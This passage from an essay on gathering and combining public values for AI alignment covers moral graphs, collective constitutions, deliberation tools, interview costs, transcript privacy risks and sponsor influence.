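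Reversed stories would directly test how much approval depends on the storytelling. Half of the participants could read about a mother who moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half about a mother who discovers that curiosity without discipline leaves her son with ten unfinished projects. If 85% approve of the first story and 70% approve of the second, people are mostly responding to the storytelling. The researchers suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' conversations, which would be more authentic but would still not present the opposing side.

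PageRank also assumes that "wiser" carries along a chain, so that if B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. For one person in one context, this follows almost from the definition. But the arrows in a chain come from different people, and majorities can contradict each other even when every individual is consistent:

| Share of people | Least wise | In between | Wisest |
|---|---|---|---|
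| 20% | Discipline | Curiosity | Finishing |
| 40% | Finishing | Discipline | Curiosity |
| 40% | Curiosity | Finishing | Discipline |

In this invented population, 60% consider curiosity wiser than discipline, and 60% consider finishing wiser than curiosity. Finishing would rank first in a graph with only those two arrows, but 80% of the same people consider discipline wiser than finishing.

The rule against contested arrows makes such an extreme case unlikely. If 90% of people support each of two arrows, at least 80% must accept the whole chain. But this guaranteed minimum shrinks with each added arrow and reaches zero at ten. Klingefjord and colleagues say the assumption seems to hold for at least one step, and call for more research. They base this on participants accepting their own card's position between its two neighbours. They did not ask participants to compare the neighbours with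 each other, which would have tested the chain.

They also expect that some conflicts have no wiser value to resolve them, because one side can win only if the other loses. For these, they suggest voting or giving people different models. In the trial, the graph gave no recommendation between two values about 4% of the time.

### A constitution, a group statement and a slate

Other researchers have combined people's views without asking which are wiser. The best-known attempts used models that are now several generations old.

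In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used bridging to write a "constitution", a list of principles against which a model judges its own replies during training. In Polis, 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators reduced to 275. The researchers selected statements in order of group-aware consensus, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic had written for Claude. They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, both comparable to Claude Instant 1.2 from 2023.

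The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did equally well in language and mathematics. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed its principles. They also selected each principle separately, so the model had no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. This is only partly fair, because either of the two groups that Polis found could block a statement. A smaller minority could not, since a statement that 5% of one group reject and everyone else supports still scores 0.95.

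Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes one statement for a whole group. One model drafts candidate statements from people's written opinions, and another predicts how each person would rate them. Participants criticise the result, and the system revises it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Their views also tended to converge. The preference was modest, with the AI statements winning a little over 56% of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026).

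*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the "common ground" in these statements means propositions that people accept for the sake of the conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. The statements are therefore not records of what people value. Some critics also think that designing a system to maximise agreement reflects a misunderstanding of deliberation, which can succeed even if people only learn exactly where they disagree.

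*Generative social choice* preserves disagreement by producing several statements, called a slate. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) define a slate of k statements as fair to n people if the people can be divided equally among the statements so that no group of n/k or more has a legitimate complaint. A group has one if all its members would rate the same missing statement at or above some level, and all rate their assigned statements below that level. With 100 people and five statements, 20 people could complain if they would all rate the same missing statement "excellent" and all rated their assigned statements lower.

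The procedure looks for a statement that 20 people will rate highly, sets those 20 aside and repeats the search with the rest. Fish and colleagues prove that this produces a fair slate of statements if the language model predicts ratings and writes statements perfectly. In practice, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

In August 2024, researchers used GPT-4o to summarise the views of 100 Americans on abortion in five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers then matched another 100 people to the statements in equal groups, and 84 felt that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o wrote five statements from a simple prompt, without the fairness guarantee, the figure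 was 78. The theory behind the guarantee therefore seems to have added little in this case, though it might matter more on a subject where a model's first attempt leaves out a minority's view.

A slate of statements includes the disagreement over whether abortion is permissible, which the values cards left out. But a chatbot can't follow five conflicting statements in one reply, so someone still has to choose among them or decide which statement to use for which users.

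### Accepting a decision one opposed

Nothing in the values trial was binding. The Meaning Alignment Institute expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had real consequences that some people disliked. It planned a larger graph with 100 scenarios and participants from around the world, and in 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were training a model on a new graph. No published comparison seems to show whether people prefer such a model. Moats and Ganguly report that the institute has since applied its methods to subjects other than AI. The 2025 paper by Edelman and colleagues extended the theory to institutions.

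*Losers' consent* is political scientists' term for the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI interviews could strengthen it. The study randomly assigned 181 Americans to four groups. One group had a 45-minute spoken interview with GPT-4o about their lives and their views on work. Another explored a display that placed other participants by their predicted support for a policy and played recordings of them describing their experiences. A third group did both, and the fourth did neither.

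Everyone voted on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. After each vote, the groups with the display explored it, and then everyone learned that the decision had gone against them. The researchers had arranged this because people scrutinise a process most closely when they lose.

Among people who had not been interviewed, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it was made by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, though this estimate was less certain. The display did not measurably change people's positions on the policies. The interview alone made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on trust. This supports the suspicion that the high ratings in the values trial came partly from the interview itself rather than from how the graph combined the results.

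The interview and the display did not work well together, as the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more invested in the process, so they reacted more strongly when the decision went against them. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the size of this effect is uncertain. If it is real, asking people at length what they value could make it harder for them to accept a result that favours someone else's values.

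## What interviewing a whole population would require

All of these ways of combining values need records from very many people. In the trial by Klingefjord and colleagues, the typical participant took 15 minutes, and the software used about 35,000 tokens (units of text, often shorter than a word) per person. At that rate, a million interviews would take 250,000 hours of participants' time, or about 125 full-time working years, and would use about 35 billion tokens.

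### What a million interviews would cost

AI companies charge less for input (text the model reads) than for output (text it writes). Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report what share of their tokens was input. If it was four fifths, a million interviews would cost about $504,000 with Fable 5.2, $126,000 with Sol and $6,300 with Luna.

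These estimates may be too low, because current models often reason at length before they reply, and customers usually pay for that reasoning as output. If Fable 5.2 wrote another 35,000 tokens per person, the bill would rise to $1.9 million. Spoken interviews would add $750,000 at OpenAI's rate of five cents a minute for voice sessions, not counting the cost of the underlying model.

Paying participants costs more. Klingefjord and colleagues recruited through Prolific. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends paying at least $12 an hour, and Prolific charges universities and non-profits a fee of one third on top of that. That comes to $4 per interview, or $4 million in total. At the lowest pay Prolific allows, $8 an hour, the total would still be $2.7 million. Relying on volunteers would save this money but overrepresent people with spare time and an interest in AI.

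Klingefjord and colleagues say they limited their trial to Americans because of cost. At current prices, interviewing 500 people with Fable 5.2 would cost about $250 in computing, and recruiting and paying them would cost $2,000. A cheaper model would save at most 50 cents per person, which is a poor reason to use one that nobody has tested as an interviewer.

### Inviting some people back

A large study needs checks on whether another interview would have produced the same record. Researchers could invite 12,000 randomly chosen participants back after four weeks, 600 in each of 20 language groups, and randomly assign them to one of three interviewers:

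- the same AI interviewer, which shows how much records vary when only time has passed
- an AI interviewer built on a different model
- a trained person who speaks the participant's language and follows the same guide

Everyone returns after the same interval, so any difference in agreement too large to be chance must come from the interviewer. Suppose the two records match for 65% of people interviewed twice by the same model, 60% of those interviewed by two different models, and 45% of those interviewed by a model and then a person. Changing the model would then matter little, but the human interviewers would be recording something different from the models. To find out which record is better, researchers could show participants both of their records and a stranger's, all unlabeled.

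With 4,000 people per interviewer, this design has a good chance of detecting an overall difference of about 3 points. Within a single language, with 200 people per interviewer, it could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. Some people will not come back, so researchers would have to invite more than 12,000 and compare the first records of those who returned with those of people who did not.

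People also need to code some of the transcripts in their original language, without seeing the model's codes. Both the coders and the model should be able to record that someone expressed no value. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a project in which Claude answered researchers' questions about users' conversations, and warns that Claude will always give an answer if the question requires one. For example, if asked about users' attitudes to running, Claude might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes exercise.

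### How many transcripts people would have to read

Suppose the model codes 80% of transcripts correctly in one group and 70% in another. The number of human-coded transcripts needed in each group to detect that difference is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two accuracies. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 transcripts per group.

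With more groups, there are more pairs to compare and more chances of a false alarm. If researchers divide the 5% risk equally among all the pairs, each group needs more transcripts as well:

| Groups | Pairs | Transcripts per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 290 | 580 |
| 10 | 45 | 620 | 6,200 |
| 20 | 190 | 750 | 15,000 |
| 70 | 2,415 | 960 | 67,000 |

Comparing each group only with the average of all the others would take fewer transcripts, about 330 for each of 20 groups, or 6,600 in total. But dividing the speakers of each of 20 languages into three levels of education makes 60 groups, which would need about 22,000 transcripts even with this method.

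When comparing groups, the model's sensitivity, or how often it detects a value in people who hold it, often matters more than its overall accuracy. Only transcripts from people who hold the value can be used to measure sensitivity. Detecting a 10-point difference in sensitivity takes about 730 transcripts per group if 40% of each group hold the value, and about 2,900 if only 10% do. Researchers could reduce these numbers by having people read a larger share of the transcripts in which the value seems likely to appear, as long as the analysis accounts for this.

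### The full bill

The cost of these checks depends on wages. The estimate in the table assumes $40 an hour for interviewers and coders, an hour of work per human interview, and two coders who each spend 20 minutes on each of 15,000 transcripts. Interviewing would then cost $160,000 and coding $400,000. Recruiting and paying the returning participants would add $48,000.

| Item | Cost for a million people |
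|---|---|
| Participants' time | $3,000,000 |
| Recruitment fee | $1,000,000 |
| Checks | $608,000 |
| Computing with Claude Fable 5.2 | $504,000 |
| Computing with GPT-6 Sol, as an alternative | $126,000 |

With Fable 5.2, participants' time and recruitment would make up nearly four fifths of the total cost, and computing about a tenth. The checks would cost slightly more than computing with Fable 5.2 and almost five times as much as computing with Sol, though heavy use of reasoning could make computing more expensive than the checks. At the same rate, wages alone would cost $40 million if people conducted all the interviews.

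The cost of checking depends on the number of groups and hardly at all on the number of participants. In a study of 100,000 people, checking would cost more than participants and computing combined, so researchers running smaller studies have more reason to skip it. Reducing a study from a million people to 900,000 would save enough to pay for about three quarters of its checks. This would be worthwhile because the extra 100,000 volunteers do nothing to correct the bias in who volunteers.

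### Transcripts that identify people

An interview transcript can identify someone because it mentions facts that people can find elsewhere. Ana's neighbours would recognise her from the daughter, the violin and the one difficult tune. Someone's 57 ratings on Schwartz's questionnaire are probably unique, but nobody else has a copy to match them with.

Anthropic published the transcripts of its 1,250 interviews with professionals in December 2025, after redacting some details. Scientists mentioned published work in 24 of the interviews. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of these to particular publications using widely available AI tools. Some of the publications had a single author, which identified the participant. In several cases, participants became identifiable only because the AI interviewer's follow-up questions drew out more detail, so probing that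 improves the record also increases the risk to participants.

When Li reported this, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told people in the general sample that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, so they could reasonably have expected to stay anonymous, whatever the consent form said.

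Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, later examined all 1,250 transcripts and found 43 matches that held up under repeated checking, or 3.4%. At that rate, a million published transcripts would expose about 34,000 people. The number could be lower, because many people have less personal information online than these professionals, or higher, because AI tools keep improving. The matches are also uncertain, because Wen and Li had no list of the participants' names to check them against.

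A values interview could do more harm than an interview about work. The values trial, for example, included the 60 conversations about having or considering an abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues consider it a strength that anyone can trace a winning value back to what individual participants said, but this also lets anyone find those conversations.

### What protection removes

To test protective measures, Wen and Li built 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people. They tried several measures on 143 of the interviews that at least one AI system had already matched to the right person.

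| Protection | Share of characters changed | Average rate of correct identification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| Masking names, places and similar terms | 0.42% | 62% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 46% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 2.64% | 35% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34% |

No measure protected everyone. In 85% of the interviews, at least one of the 12 systems tested still identified the person after masking. False details kept all 12 systems from identifying the person in only 44 of the 143 interviews. The average rates are high because Wen and Li chose interviews that were already vulnerable to identification, so the rates can be used to compare the measures but not to estimate the risk to an ordinary participant.

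The share of characters changed understates what is lost, because the details that identify people often also show what they care about. Some changes are harmless, such as replacing Ana's violin with a cello. But one participant accepted her card "only with fellow Christians." Replacing her religion would attribute to her a belief she does not hold, and removing it would make her objection impossible to understand. Protected transcripts are therefore a poor basis for checking values cards.

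It may be safer not to publish transcripts. In the project with the rule about forced answers, outside researchers saw only descriptions and counts of groups of conversations, and Anthropic dropped any group below a minimum size. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify users from the results and could not. However, a minimum size also removes values that few people hold, and outsiders who never see a transcript cannot tell whether the model coded it correctly. A study of values could let independent coders, bound by confidentiality, read transcripts on a secure system and publish only the results.

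Participants in Anthropic's own interviews agree to broader uses of their answers. Under its privacy policy for interviews, Anthropic may use responses for research and to improve its products and models, including through training. It may publish de-identified responses and share data with selected outside researchers or journalists. Anthropic says that for interviews since 23 March 2026, it publishes and shares data according to the choices people make during the session. It may also combine a person's answers with summaries of how they use Claude, and link those answers across studies. According to an Anthropic help page, the company stores the contents of an interview for at most five years.

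"De-identified" means only that the company has removed obvious identifiers, and removing them did not protect the six scientists. Participants would have a more meaningful choice if researchers asked separately for permission to analyse a transcript and to publish it. Researchers could also let participants read the transcript and strike out passages before anyone stores it.

### When the sponsor sells the AI

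In Anthropic's own interviews, a company that sells AI chooses the questions, supplies the interviewer and publishes the results.

Question wording can favour the sponsor even if nobody intends it to. In the study of 81,000 Claude users, the interviewer raised the subject of worries by asking whether AI could be developed in ways contrary to people's vision or values. This assumes companies will keep developing AI, so someone who wants them to stop has to reject the question. In Anthropic's survey of the American public, which included slowing development for safety as an option, 27% put it among their top three ways to make sure AI benefits humanity.

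A sponsor can also choose which results to act on. Among the 81,000 users, 11.7% worried that AI is too restricted and 10.8% that it is too agreeable. A company could cite the first figure to justify loosening its safeguards or the second to justify making its model less flattering, and either change would address a concern that users raised.

Companies do have advantages. Anthropic can recruit tens of thousands of people through its own product, afford the computing and change Claude in response to what they say. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says that the team turns its findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, new tests and product improvements. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the company promised to report publicly what it does about people's questions and where it falls short. So far its account of the 81,000 interviews is fairly general, saying that they confirmed the importance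 of work already under way and suggested new questions. A change that the company would not otherwise have made would be better evidence that the interviews influenced it.

Anthropic has also published unflattering results about AI companies, including itself. Americans in its survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI less than any other institution listed, while 43% trusted independent experts, nearly three times the share that trusted AI companies. This low trust is an argument for having someone other than Anthropic run such studies.

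The best-known independent example is the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, which gathers the public's views on AI so that they can influence its development. The project's *Global Dialogues Challenge* describes thousands of responses from more than 70 countries and promises that the data will always be open. Outsiders can therefore repeat the analysis or ask their own questions. However, the organisation does not control any leading model, and its *Democracy and AI* says that those who oversee AI have little usable leverage.

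Independence is also a matter of degree. OpenAI hosted the event where the project announced the winners of a contest to build things with its data, and an OpenAI researcher was one of the judges. Such ties help an organisation get heard inside the companies, but may make it reluctant to embarrass them. The values trial by Klingefjord and colleagues also received funding from OpenAI, and one of its three authors did most of the work while employed there.

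Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* acknowledges that analyses published by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions. In the pilot it describes, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR designed their own studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, users' privacy, confidential information and material that would help people break its rules. The researchers could publish findings inconvenient for the company, but Anthropic chose partners it already knew, paid for the analysis and had the final say on which results to hand over. It redacted or withheld between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, and dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading results.

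This arrangement would suit interviews about values if the outside body had more power. The company could recruit participants and pay for the interviews, while the outside body wrote the questions, held the transcripts and decided what to publish. To measure the sponsor's influence, researchers could randomly assign some participants to an interview that carried a university's name and used another company's model. If those people were much more critical of AI than the other participants, the company's own figures would need a warning.

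### How often to ask again

Anthropic has not said how often it would repeat its survey of the public. The right interval for a survey of values depends on how fast values change and how small a change researchers want to detect.

Suppose 40% of a country's people hold a value and the share rises by half a point a year. Detecting that change after one year would take about 150,000 randomly chosen people in each round. After four years the change would be 2 points, and about 9,500 people per round would be enough. The World Values Survey has run in waves roughly five years apart, which seems about right for broad values, since differences between yearly surveys would mostly be noise.

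Researchers may need to ask people every year how an AI system should behave, because people's experience of these systems is changing quickly. The scenarios used in the interviews also go out of date faster than people's values do. A question about the weapons of the January 6th rioters divided Americans when Klingefjord and colleagues chose it, but it may mean little to people who were children at the time.

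Interviewing the same people each time makes changes easier to detect. If people's answers in two rounds correlate at 0.6, the number of participants needed per round could fall from 9,500 to about 3,800. But researchers must then keep a way to link each person's interviews, and people are easier to identify from several transcripts than from one. Anthropic's assessment of the privacy risks in its pilot relied partly on the fact that each study draws a new random sample, and the company says it would reconsider that assessment if it followed people over time. People also drop out, or learn to give the answers they think are expected. Replacing a quarter of the participants in each round would limit both problems.

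The AI model that conducts the interviews will probably change between rounds as well. If an error makes the new model find a value 2 percentage points more often than the old one, the result will look like four years of change in the population, so researchers should use both models in at least one round.

A fixed schedule works less well for records that affect how an AI system treats one person. If Ana's assistant relies on her card about finishing things, she should not have to wait five years to tell it that her daughter has taken up the violin again and that she now worries about the girl practising too much.
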